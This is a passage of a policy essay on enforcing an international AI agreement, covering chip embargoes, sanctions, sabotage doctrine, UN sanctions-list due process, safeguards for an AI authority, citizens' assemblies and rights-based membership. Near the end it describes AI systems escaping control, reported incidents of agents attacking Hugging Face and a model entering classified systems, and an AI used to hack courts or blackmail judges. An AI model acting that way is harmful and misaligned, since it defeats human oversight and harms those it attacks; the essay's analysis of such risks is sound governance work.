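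Closing markets would do less against China, because several of its leading developers release models that anyone can download. A ban would keep them from selling services abroad but would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

### Withholding chips and machines

A country without advanced chips cannot train a frontier model, even if its laws allow it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) traces the current American restrictions on China to the first Trump administration, which targeted specific companies such as Huawei. The Biden administration widened the restrictions considerably.

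Stopping chip sales is quick, but it takes effect slowly because chips already delivered continue to work. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. If the United States broke the rules, it could probably finish several dangerous training runs on its existing chips before a foreign embargo mattered. Only the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could impose a serious embargo, and all of them depend on American military support.

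Chinese developers are more exposed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have already tested. If China broke an agreement, the United States could also respond by holding back new models. But it has denied China the best chips and machines for years, so it has fewer new restrictions to threaten.

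The people who control a penalty must also be willing to use it. Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and approved a more capable chip that December. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the administration also held back new controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting a trade truce. China therefore has good reason to doubt that Washington would accept large losses to punish a breach of an AI treaty.

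U.S. technology controls also leak. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) call the present system "the worst of both worlds" because important technology still reaches China while American companies have less incentive to invest.

Withholding supplies is also easy to abuse, since it gives a few governments power over other countries' economies. A commentary from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition formed in December 2025 that shares chips, computing power and minerals among countries aligned with Washington. A poor country with excellent safety laws might still go without chips because of its foreign policy.

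Even within one country, officials can impose such restrictions and then negotiate their removal in private. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal talks ended the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. They cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. An AI treaty should therefore require members to publish the reason for an embargo and the steps that would end it.

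### Brakes agreed in advance

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that despite their distrust, the two countries agree on warning signs of dangerous abilities, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to cheat on tests. When a sign appeared, both countries would slow or pause certain kinds of development before the dangerous ability arrived. They would need to agree only on a few disasters that neither wants, and could still disagree about censorship and privacy.

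Wagman doesn't expect perfect verification. She wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that compliance is the better choice. In simple terms, a government that cares only about its own advantage will comply if

*d* × *S* > *G*

where *d* is the chance that others catch it, *S* is the cost it suffers if they do, and *G* is what it gains by cheating. If the gain were worth $300 billion and the chance of being caught were 60 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $500 billion.

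Trade penalties could be large enough to deter violations that bring ordinary commercial advantages. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance might put *G* so high that no trade penalty would be enough. It might also expect to win before the penalty took effect. To stop a race for superintelligence, enforcers therefore have to interrupt the project or convince the government that nobody could control what it was building. A government convinced of this would consider *G* negative and have a reason to stop even without monitoring.

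If one superpower breaks the agreement, the most likely penalty is that the other resumes its own AI development. This penalty is quick, needs no outside court, and leaves private citizens alone. But it also restarts the race that the agreement was meant to stop, so each government may ignore small violations to preserve it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use a different threat to get an agreement to begin with. They argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides. This could work if Beijing believed the offer was fair, but otherwise the threat would look like another attempt to hold China back.

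### From sanctions to sabotage

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, relies on increasingly severe measures. Members would first deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members would use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

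Sanctions on states are often too slow for this purpose. The UN first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and the agreement that limited the programme came almost nine years later. A country that still had its chips could finish a training run in months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if members dismantled the chips and the factories. They propose keeping the hardware in use because the world would otherwise lose the benefits of existing AI.

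The measures are also aimed mainly at weaker countries. If the United States or China were the violator, it could veto a surprise inspection, and the other would have to act alone.

Each member would also punish scientists who carried out banned research. A footnote suggests that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A government could abuse such a serious charge by bringing it against a scientist who had only criticised the government.

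*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats sabotage as the main means of enforcement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if one superpower tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and that fear of sabotage would stop any of them from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that nuclear war would destroy both sides.

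The sabotage could begin with spies who quietly damage a training run. It might then escalate to cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The threat of attack on AI projects that are bids for dominance would apply to both superpowers, unlike most other means of enforcement. It would need no treaty and could take effect within hours. But nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas nobody can easily tell when an AI project has become a bid for dominance. Suppose 5 of every 100 large secret projects are such bids, and intelligence agencies recognise four of them but wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the other 95. A government that attacked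 on suspicion would then have 13 or 14 targets, about 70 per cent of them harmless.

Sabotage may also achieve little. A government can keep copies of a model in several places, so destroying one data centre will not remove them all. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear work into a larger secret programme.

The table compares the main means of enforcement. The times are rough estimates that assume members have already agreed on the rules.

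| Means | Time to take effect | Main danger of abuse | If the United States or China is the violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public listing | One to three years | Governments repress critics to get off the list | It can probably block its own listing |
| Closing markets | Weeks to months | Buyers use safety rules to protect their own companies | Can hurt its companies, but invites retaliation |
| Withholding chips and machines | Months to years | Suppliers punish countries for their foreign policy | Weak against the United States, partly used up against China |
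| Resuming one's own development | Days to months | A false accusation serves as an excuse to race | Available to both, but ends the restraint |
| Sanctions on the whole economy | Years | Ordinary people suffer for their rulers' decisions | Very costly for everyone who trades with it |
| Sabotage or attack | Hours to days | A state cripples a rival's harmless industry | Possible, with a serious risk of war |

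Listing and closed markets are probably enough to make a company or a small country comply, provided the penalties increase in steps. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for such intermediate options in response to the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No penalty in the table is both strong and safe to use against a superpower.

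### Where enforcement could start a war

The clearest danger is an open attack on a data centre in the United States or China. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and either would probably treat a missile strike on its territory as an act of war. The attack would also be hard to justify legally, because the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

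Covert sabotage is less provocative, but the victim may misread it. A cyberattack on a power station that supplies a data centre could also cut electricity to a military base. Officials there might conclude that a larger attack had begun, especially if they could not tell who was responsible. A government that expected sabotage might also hide its projects or rush to finish them, which would make accidents and mistaken attacks more likely.

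Economic pressure can also lead to war. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which had bought about 80 per cent of its supply from America. Japan decided to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia, and in December it attacked Pearl Harbor, partly to keep the American navy from interfering. A total chip embargo could put similar pressure on China to seize Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory and which is the main producer of those chips.

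An inspector's report can be dangerous if another state is already preparing to attack. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel bombed Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Israel had planned the operation long before, so the finding probably did not cause it. But Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, and the outside world knew less about its nuclear programme than before.

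An AI agreement could reduce these risks by forbidding attacks on any site open to inspectors. A government that feared attack would then have a reason to let inspectors in. The agreement could also ban sabotage of power grids and military communications, and require a private warning and time to respond before any severe penalty. Although a cheating government could use that time to hide evidence, an innocent one would have a chance to show that the accusation was wrong.

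## Keeping the authority from abusing its power

An authority that can halt a dangerous AI model within hours can also halt a harmless one. It often cannot hear the developer's side first, because a warning would give a dishonest developer time to copy the model or destroy evidence. The UN Security Council faced the same problem when it began freezing suspected terrorists' money, and it took more than a decade to correct the resulting injustices.

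### The terrorist sanctions list

In October 1999 the Security Council ordered every state to freeze the assets of the Taliban, the Afghan rulers who were sheltering Osama bin Laden. In December 2000 it extended the freeze to bin Laden and people associated with him. A committee of the Council's 15 members kept the list. A government could propose a name, which went on the list unless a committee member objected within 48 hours. The listed people had no hearing before or after they were listed, and the committee did not tell them its reasons.

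Removing a name from the list required all 15 members to agree, so mistakes were much easier to make than to correct. If each member independently blocked a justified removal one time in 20, only 46 per cent of justified removals would succeed (0.95^15).

On 17 October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United States suspected of financing al-Qaida. Two days later the European Union froze his assets in Europe. Kadi denied the accusation and sued in the EU's courts. In 2005 the lower court dismissed his case, because states' duties under the UN Charter override their duties under other treaties. On 3 September 2008 the EU's highest court reversed that decision. It held that judges must check every EU measure against fundamental rights, even one that carries out a Security Council resolution, and that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to go to court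 and to keep his property.

The court accepted that nobody had to warn Kadi before his assets were first frozen, because a warning would have let him move the money. But it said the EU should have given him its reasons then or soon afterwards, and almost seven years later the EU still had not done so.

The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the allegations, considered his reply and froze his assets again. The lower court annulled the new freeze in 2010 and doubted that a measure nearly ten years old was still temporary. The UN committee removed Kadi from its list on 5 October 2012, almost 11 years after adding him. In July 2013 the highest court ruled that most of the allegations were specific enough to answer, but that the EU had produced no evidence for them.

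### The ombudsperson

In December 2009, 15 months after the first Kadi judgment, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests from people who wanted to be removed from the list. At first the ombudsperson could only report to the committee, which still needed unanimity to remove anyone. Under a rule the Council adopted in June 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 committee members vote to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council.

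By March 2024 the ombudsperson's office had completed 100 cases, according to its report to the UN Security Council (2024). The petitioners won 70 of them, which took 65 people and 28 organisations off the list. By February 2018 petitioners had won 57 of 74 cases, according to an earlier report to the Council. Their success rate therefore fell from 77 per cent in those cases to 50 per cent in the next 26, perhaps because people with the strongest cases applied first.

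These figures do not show that 70 per cent of the listings were wrong. Only people who thought they could win had much reason to apply. The ombudsperson also considers whether a listing is justified now, so someone who has left a terrorist group can succeed even if the original listing was right. Still, before the office existed, most of these petitioners had little hope of getting off the list.

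Several faults remain:

- Governments decide whether the ombudsperson may see their secret evidence, and the petitioner usually sees none of it.
- People who win receive no compensation.
- Entries have no expiry date. A notice from the UN Security Council (2025) includes an entry that the committee reviewed in 2010, 2018 and 2021 and kept each time. That person may belong on the list, but the burden of getting off it stays with the person.
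- The office lacks secure independence. The Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati resigned as ombudsperson in 2021 and complained of this.
- Important people have a quicker way out. Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* records that in 2025 the Security Council itself removed Syria's transitional president and interior minister.

The history supports acting first when delay would defeat the purpose and officials can undo the action. It doesn't support a slow review afterward, because the need for surprise ends once the money is frozen or the model is switched off. It also suggests that reviewers need leverage. The Council improved its procedure after European judges showed they would block its orders in Europe, whereas years of complaints from listed people had achieved much less.

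### What human rights law allows in an emergency

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, sets a standard for emergency powers. Article 4 lets a state suspend some rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and the state must notify the other parties to the treaty.

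Even in an emergency, no government may suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, or freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Nor may it punish people for acts that were legal when they did them, which would protect a scientist who published AI research before a ban. But governments can suspend the rights to privacy, free expression and free association, so the absolute rights would do little to prevent mass surveillance. Most of the protection must come from the rules on necessity and proportionality.

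The best-known guide to those rules is the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985), which legal experts drafted in 1984. Under these non-binding principles, a restriction must meet a pressing need, pursue a legitimate aim, be proportionate to that aim and use the least restrictive means that will work. The state must prove that the restriction meets these conditions, and its own judgement is not conclusive.

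Suppose testers find a public model giving useful help with making a dangerous virus. If a filter on biological questions would stop this, the authority should order the filter and leave the rest of the model alone. If users can easily defeat the filter, the authority may suspend the model. It must not read every user's conversations, because the suspension already removes the danger. The suspension must end once the developer has a working fix.

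The Siracusa Principles prohibit emergency measures based on "an apprehension of potential danger". This rule is hard to reconcile with preventing an AI catastrophe, because the danger from superintelligence is still potential, and by the time it is imminent, nobody may be able to stop it.

This rule covers only the suspension of rights, so the conflict is narrower than it looks. Stopping a company's training run usually suspends no right in the Covenant, which does not protect property or trade. (European law does, which is why Kadi could rely on it.) A parliament can pass an ordinary law that requires companies to stop at a capability threshold, without declaring an emergency. Banning research or monitoring private messages does affect Covenant rights. A government can sometimes justify these measures under the ordinary tests, but it needs much stronger evidence than a general fear of AI.

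The Covenant also binds states, not international organisations, so an AI authority's officials may have no treaty obligation to apply these tests unless its charter includes them.

### How each safeguard works

**A narrow mandate** lists the activities the authority may act on, such as very large training runs or a model's escape from a test, and bars it from acting on anything else. Without such limits, officials can turn a power against new targets. According to REDRESS's *Sanctions at a Crossroads as U.S. Misuse Continues*, critics accused the Trump administration of using sanctions against political enemies, and cited its sanctioning and later delisting of the Brazilian judge Alexandre de Moraes. The member states, not the authority's director, should decide whether to add an activity to the list.

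**Separate roles** keep the people who raise an alarm from judging whether they were right. The World Bank separates roles this way when it punishes companies for fraud on its projects. Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026) describes an investigating unit, an office that handles suspensions, and a Sanctions Board. In an AI authority, technical staff could detect a danger, a council could decide what to do, and a court could review the decision. The separation would offer little protection if one director appointed all three or controlled their budgets.

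**Published reasons** let a developer answer an accusation and let outsiders notice when the authority treats similar companies differently. The authority can give the developer full reasons within a day but withhold details of a flaw from the public until the developer fixes it. A fixed limit on secrecy, perhaps 90 days unless a judge extends it, would stop officials from citing an old danger to keep information secret indefinitely.

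**Sunset clauses** should apply to individual orders as well as to the authority's powers. Without expiry dates, lists fill up with entries that nobody needs. Global Sanctions' *US removes 84 people and entities from SDN list under ‘modernisation initiative’* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the American government removed 84 people and organisations from its main sanctions list, including some people who had died. Renewal should require fresh evidence. If a council wrongly renews an order 20 per cent of the time, three independent votes would all be wrong in only 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2^3), but if it reads the same file each time, the third vote may be no more reliable than the first.

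**Court review** has to start before a short order is extended. If a duty officer can stop a model for 72 hours, a judge should hear the developer within that time. A full ruling could follow within 60 days, and the order should lapse if the judges miss that deadline. The judges must see the secret evidence, or they would have to rely on the officials' account of it. The charter has to create this court or let national courts review the orders, because international organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits.

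Judges will find it difficult to weigh the cost of an order against the harm it might prevent. An order that costs a company $100 million seems justified if it removes a 5 per cent chance of $10 billion in damage, because the expected loss is $500 million. But an official could use the same reasoning to justify almost any order by claiming a tiny chance that billions of people will die. The court should therefore ask for evidence of the probability, such as test results that an independent laboratory can reproduce.

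**Compensation** makes the authority bear some of the cost of its mistakes. The Siracusa Principles call for it when emergency measures cause injustice, and in 2014 an EU court awarded an Iranian company €50,000 for the harm a wrongful sanctions listing did to its reputation. If three duty officers wrongly order halts in response to 49 per cent of false alarms, as in the earlier example, 98 false alarms would lead to 48 unnecessary halts, costing $48 million at $1 million each. The money should come from a separate fund, because an officer who has to protect a small budget may ignore a real emergency.

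**A right to leave** gives members a final defence if the authority becomes oppressive, but it also lets a government leave to build a forbidden model. Requiring a year's notice, with inspections continuing during that year, would make it harder to leave suddenly. The United States had to wait a year to leave the WHO after announcing its departure in January 2025. The right to leave protects governments rather than their citizens, since a dictator might want to stay in an oppressive authority. Members should therefore also be able to dissolve the authority by a vote that no single state can veto.

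### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Courts can keep an authority within its mandate, but somebody has to decide how much risk the public should accept. Governments and AI companies both have a stake in that decision. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose giving ordinary people a role through a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

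Landemore and Tang begin with the stag hunt, a problem in game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave for a hare because the others might leave first. The stag represents a safe pace of AI development, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing. Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. That requires verification and a witness every side trusts. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival government.

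Whether this works depends on what governments want. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, racing together 2 and slowing down alone 0. A country then does better by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and a trusted witness could raise its estimate above that level. But if racing alone is worth 5, because the winner expects to dominate the world, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so assurance would be useless without penalties.

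Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery, a principle that Landemore's *What If We Fired All the Politicians?* describes as "one person, one lottery ticket". They receive pay and money for childcare, and they hear from experts. They usually meet over a few weekends, but sometimes for months.

A world assembly chosen purely at random would look strange to most governments. With 150 members, it would have about one member for every 55 million people. India and China would together have around 52 members and the United States about six, while a country of 10 million would have an 83 per cent chance of having no members. The organisers could reserve seats for small countries, but then people would not have equal chances of selection.

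Landemore set out a faster process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do and what it should never do, and would draft a common statement. People would then test and correct the statement in online discussions facilitated by AI. National assemblies and referendums would follow, and a global citizens' assembly, perhaps convened by the UN, could ratify, amend or replace the result.

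The final document would have about as much legal force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Landemore expects that countries that refuse to take part would lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. The assembly itself could not stop a training run, which is a sensible limit on a body that is unelected and cannot be voted out.

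The most obvious objection to public deliberation is that it is slow. Consultation can be quick, since Anthropic surveyed nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week in 2025, but those users answered questions and did not deliberate together. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues that deliberation may usefully slow decisions down enough to make them legitimate. That is reasonable when the authority is setting a limit on next year's models, but not when it is responding to a model that is already attacking a hospital.

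Citizens' lack of expertise matters less for some tasks than for others. The blog post *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies should set values, fix the limits of emergency powers in advance and later review whether officials respected them. Experts would diagnose incidents, and officials would respond. Training also helps, and a rival American proposal, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), would give 100 randomly chosen citizens a three-month briefing before a two-year term. They would choose three sets of rules for AI behaviour, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them.

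Capture is a more serious problem. A lottery makes it hard to bribe members in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. But whoever picks the experts and writes the briefings can steer the result, and a repressive government could threaten a member's family. Landemore's quick consultation is especially vulnerable to capture because AI companies would run it. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. Weinberg (2026) warns that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

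Critics also question whether a lottery is a good basis for democracy. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* argues that Landemore's wider plan to replace elected politicians would be undemocratic. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues for studying lasting groups of citizens and how they influence government instead. An assembly that meets for only a few weekends cannot monitor what officials do afterwards. It should therefore supplement parliaments, the press and independent organisations, and a permanent office should be required to publish the authority's response to each of the assembly's recommendations.

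### What if the authority had the strongest AI?

All of these safeguards work only if people outside the authority can see what it does and resist it. A court ruling works because officials obey it, or because others can cut off their money, electricity or staff if they refuse. An authority that controlled the most capable AI in the world would depend much less on these people.

The authority could use advanced AI to replace employees who might otherwise leak documents or refuse an unlawful order. It could also use the AI to break into its reviewers' computers, since few courts have better defences than the classified American systems that Mythos reportedly entered. It might read judges' drafts, find material for blackmail or remove evidence before an inspector arrived. Leaving the institution would give a country little protection if the remaining members had the only advanced AI.

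The authority's own AI might also escape its control. Charters and courts can deter officials with the threat of dismissal or prison, but those threats may not deter an AI system. OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a public laboratory could make the same mistake.

An authority doesn't need to train better models than the companies or keep copies of theirs, because it can learn a great deal by testing models at the developers' sites, with enough computing power and its own experts. There is still a good argument for giving it strong AI. Without it, the authority would depend on companies to explain their models, and they might mislead it. If a private laboratory had the strongest model, its owners might also be even less accountable than an international body.

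The body that orders halts should therefore not run a laboratory. If governments decide they need a public laboratory, such as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium, a separate organisation should run it, and the authority should be able to inspect it and shut it down. Different states should control its buildings, chips and power supply. At least two outside groups should have models about as capable as the laboratory's own, so that they can check its work and defend the court's computers. These measures would sacrifice some of the secrecy and speed that make a single laboratory attractive. They would also increase the risk of theft, but that risk is worth accepting because a theft would be easier to survive than a monopoly nobody can challenge.

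### A checklist for a draft charter

The rows on the court, the laboratory and the right to leave or dissolve matter most, because a captured authority could use its power to weaken every other safeguard. Governments should reject a charter that fails any of these three, even if it would be fast and effective, but they can often repair the other faults later. The time limits are suggestions.

| Part of the charter | Acceptable | Reason for refusal or repair |
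|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Names each activity and how to measure it, and only member states can add more | Covers any "AI risk", or the director can extend it |
| Human rights | Every order must pass the tests of necessity and proportionality | Rights appear only in the preamble |
| Roles | Different bodies detect, decide and review, with separate budgets | The director can appoint or dismiss reviewers |
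| First order | Reversible, lasts at most 72 hours, and needs new facts to repeat | One officer can delete a model or keep renewing a halt |
| Reasons | The developer gets them within a day and the public within 90 days, unless a judge agrees to a delay | Officials can keep them secret indefinitely |
| Court | Hears the developer within 72 hours, sees secret evidence and can cancel the order | Can only advise, or has no deadline |
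| Expiry | Orders and powers end unless a majority renews them on fresh evidence | They continue until a majority ends them |
| Compensation | A separate fund pays for wrongful orders | The authority is immune from all claims |
| Powerful members | No state can vote on an order against its own developers | A state can veto such an order |
| Leaving and dissolving | One year's notice with inspections, and no veto over dissolution | No way out, or one state can keep the authority alive |
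| Laboratory | The authority tests models but does not train or store them | It controls the strongest AI |
| Public review | An independent assembly examines each use of emergency powers, and the authority must reply publicly | Only governments and companies see the record |

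## Bringing in states that disagree about rights

A charter can require an AI authority to respect human rights, but some of the states the authority most needs as members have not ratified the main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have not signed it. Requiring ratification for membership would exclude China, the world's second AI power, but still admit Russia, Iran and North Korea, which have all joined the Covenant.

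The founders could open the authority to every state, with few or no conditions about rights, or limit membership to states that share a commitment to rights. Or rivals could sign a narrow agreement on safety and leave rights to separate treaties.

### A universal body

Supporters of a universal body can point out that AI accidents cross borders and that any country outside the rules may become a haven for reckless developers. The IAEA and the WHO admit dictatorships because a reactor fire or an epidemic in a dictatorship also harms its neighbours. Open membership would also give poorer countries a say over a technology that others build.

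The main drawback is that repressive governments can use the body's services. Interpol, which passes requests between the police forces of 196 countries, forbids political cases. Thai police nevertheless arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and received asylum in Australia, in November 2018 because Interpol had circulated a notice at Bahrain's request. Australian police had alerted Thailand to the notice. Interpol's rules bar notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled, and it withdrew this one within days, but al-Araibi spent 76 days in detention. If an AI authority circulated alerts about dangerous researchers, governments could misuse them in the same way to pursue critics.

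The UN convention against cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is a more recent test. It requires members to help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticising the ruler. The convention contains a clause protecting human rights, which Iran tried and failed to delete, and members may refuse a request if they have good reason to think it is politically motivated. These safeguards protect a dissident whose data is in a democracy, but they do much less if the data is in another dictatorship, because that government would not want to refuse.

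### A club of states that share rights

A club can set stricter rules because its members trust each other's courts and don't have to bargain with governments that reject the aim. The best example is the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Parties to the treaty must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also give people ways to challenge harmful decisions and consider whether to ban some uses. The EU, Britain, the United States and Israel were among the first to sign.

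Even these governments avoided the hardest subjects. Each may apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. Members need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. The treaty therefore has the least effect on the laboratories and armies that could cause a catastrophe.

A club also has limited reach. On the earlier estimate of countries' shares, a club with the United States but without China could cover at most 85 per cent of AI computing capacity, and a club without either could cover about 10 per cent. Countries outside the Council of Europe that did not help write its treaty can join only if every existing party agrees to invite them.

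Expelling a government can also hurt its citizens. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Russians then lost the right to complain to the European Court of Human Rights about anything their government did after 16 September that year. The expulsion was probably right, but it removed one of the last outside courts that could hear their complaints.

### Reach, technological power and rights

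No major power currently offers everything that an authority with both strength and respect for rights would need. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, lists three conditions that AI regulation must meet together if it is to serve human rights:

- *Governance reach* is the practical ability to make rules for the main developers and enforce them.
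- *Technological power* means that much of the most advanced AI, and the computing behind it, is within the regulator's jurisdiction.
- *Rights commitment* is a dedication to human rights that limits both the state and the market.

Risse says that China, the United States and the EU each meet at most two of the conditions. In his view, China meets the first two, but it sets aside its data protection laws whenever the Communist Party's control is at stake. The United States has enormous technological power but weak regulation, including no comprehensive federal privacy law, and Risse says it also has serious failings on rights. The EU has the strongest commitment to rights but builds little of the most advanced AI.

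He calls this a trilemma, although he accepts that one government could in principle meet all three conditions. The trilemma mainly affects other countries, which have to deal with three powers that each lack something important.

The trilemma explains much of the membership choice. A club led by Europe would have the rights commitment without the technology. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have the technology and the reach but could do nothing for rights. Risse's conditions are for regulation that serves human rights, whereas stopping a dangerous training run takes only reach and technological power, so rivals can cooperate on safety without agreeing about liberty. For the same reason, such cooperation would not automatically protect anyone's liberty.

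### What arms control did for Soviet dissidents

The United States and the Soviet Union tried the third option for about 25 years. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a direct teletype link between their capitals. The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 to explain that American warplanes were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. In 1972 the two countries limited their long-range missiles and missile defences, and agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing each other.

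None of this required the Soviet Union to become free, but its lack of freedom affected how each side could check the other. Soviet leaders treated foreign inspections as spying, so the treaties of the 1970s relied mainly on satellites. The Soviet Union accepted regular inspections of missile sites only in a 1987 treaty, when Mikhail Gorbachev was already relaxing censorship.

The effect on dissidents was mixed. One measure is Jewish emigration, which the Soviet government allowed partly as a concession to Washington. About 35,000 Jews left in 1973. Congress then passed a law denying normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration, and Moscow cancelled a trade agreement in protest. Only about 13,000 left in 1975. The number rose to 51,000 in 1979, when the two governments signed another arms treaty, and fell below 1,000 in 1984, when relations were very bad.

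These figures suggest that better relations helped people who wanted to leave and that trade pressure may have backfired, but they don't prove it, because the decline had begun before Congress acted. People who wanted to stay and criticise the government gained much less. Before President Nixon visited Moscow in 1974, police detained Jewish activists to keep them from protesting.

Western governments dealt with rights mainly through a separate agreement. Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, accepting Europe's existing borders, as the Soviet Union wanted, and promising to respect human rights, though the promise had no legal force. The physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents nevertheless founded a group in Moscow to record violations, and activists formed similar groups elsewhere. The Soviet government sent Orlov to a labour camp. By 1982 only three members of the Moscow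 group remained free, and they dissolved it. But the group's reports had given Western diplomats evidence to raise at later conferences. The Soviet government released Orlov in 1986 in a deal that cleared the way for a summit on nuclear weapons.

So Western governments could pursue arms control without abandoning the dissidents, but arms control did not itself protect them. The dissidents benefited when they could cite a second agreement and foreign governments kept citing it too.

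An AI treaty would be harder to separate from questions of liberty than missile treaties were, because people use AI models to read, write and ask questions, whereas no private citizen owned the missiles. Verification would also depend more on free speech, because a secret AI project may be small enough that only a whistleblower could reveal it. The physicist Andrei Sakharov argued in his 1975 Nobel lecture that disarmament and international security were impossible without an open society. He was too pessimistic about missiles, which satellites could count, but his argument is stronger for AI.

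### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway issued an appeal for international action on frontier AI. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
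2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The original list had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Denmark, Iceland, Germany, Canada, Kenya and South Africa, the president of Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed the last four countries as not free in 2025.

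The text requires AI to follow international law but does not mention human rights. That omission probably made it easier for such different governments to sign, but a government that has not joined the Covenant can follow the international law that binds it and still owe its citizens few treaty rights. This gap does little harm while the proposed institution only sets standards and calls meetings. It would matter much more if members later let the institution question researchers or order a halt.

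The list shows that states can cooperate on AI safety without sharing a political system, but not that the most important states will. The United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France, India and Japan were not on the original list.

### The Security Council and China's alternative

Two days later, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

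The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's ambassador took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Center also reports that 128 of 194 speeches in that session's general debate mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

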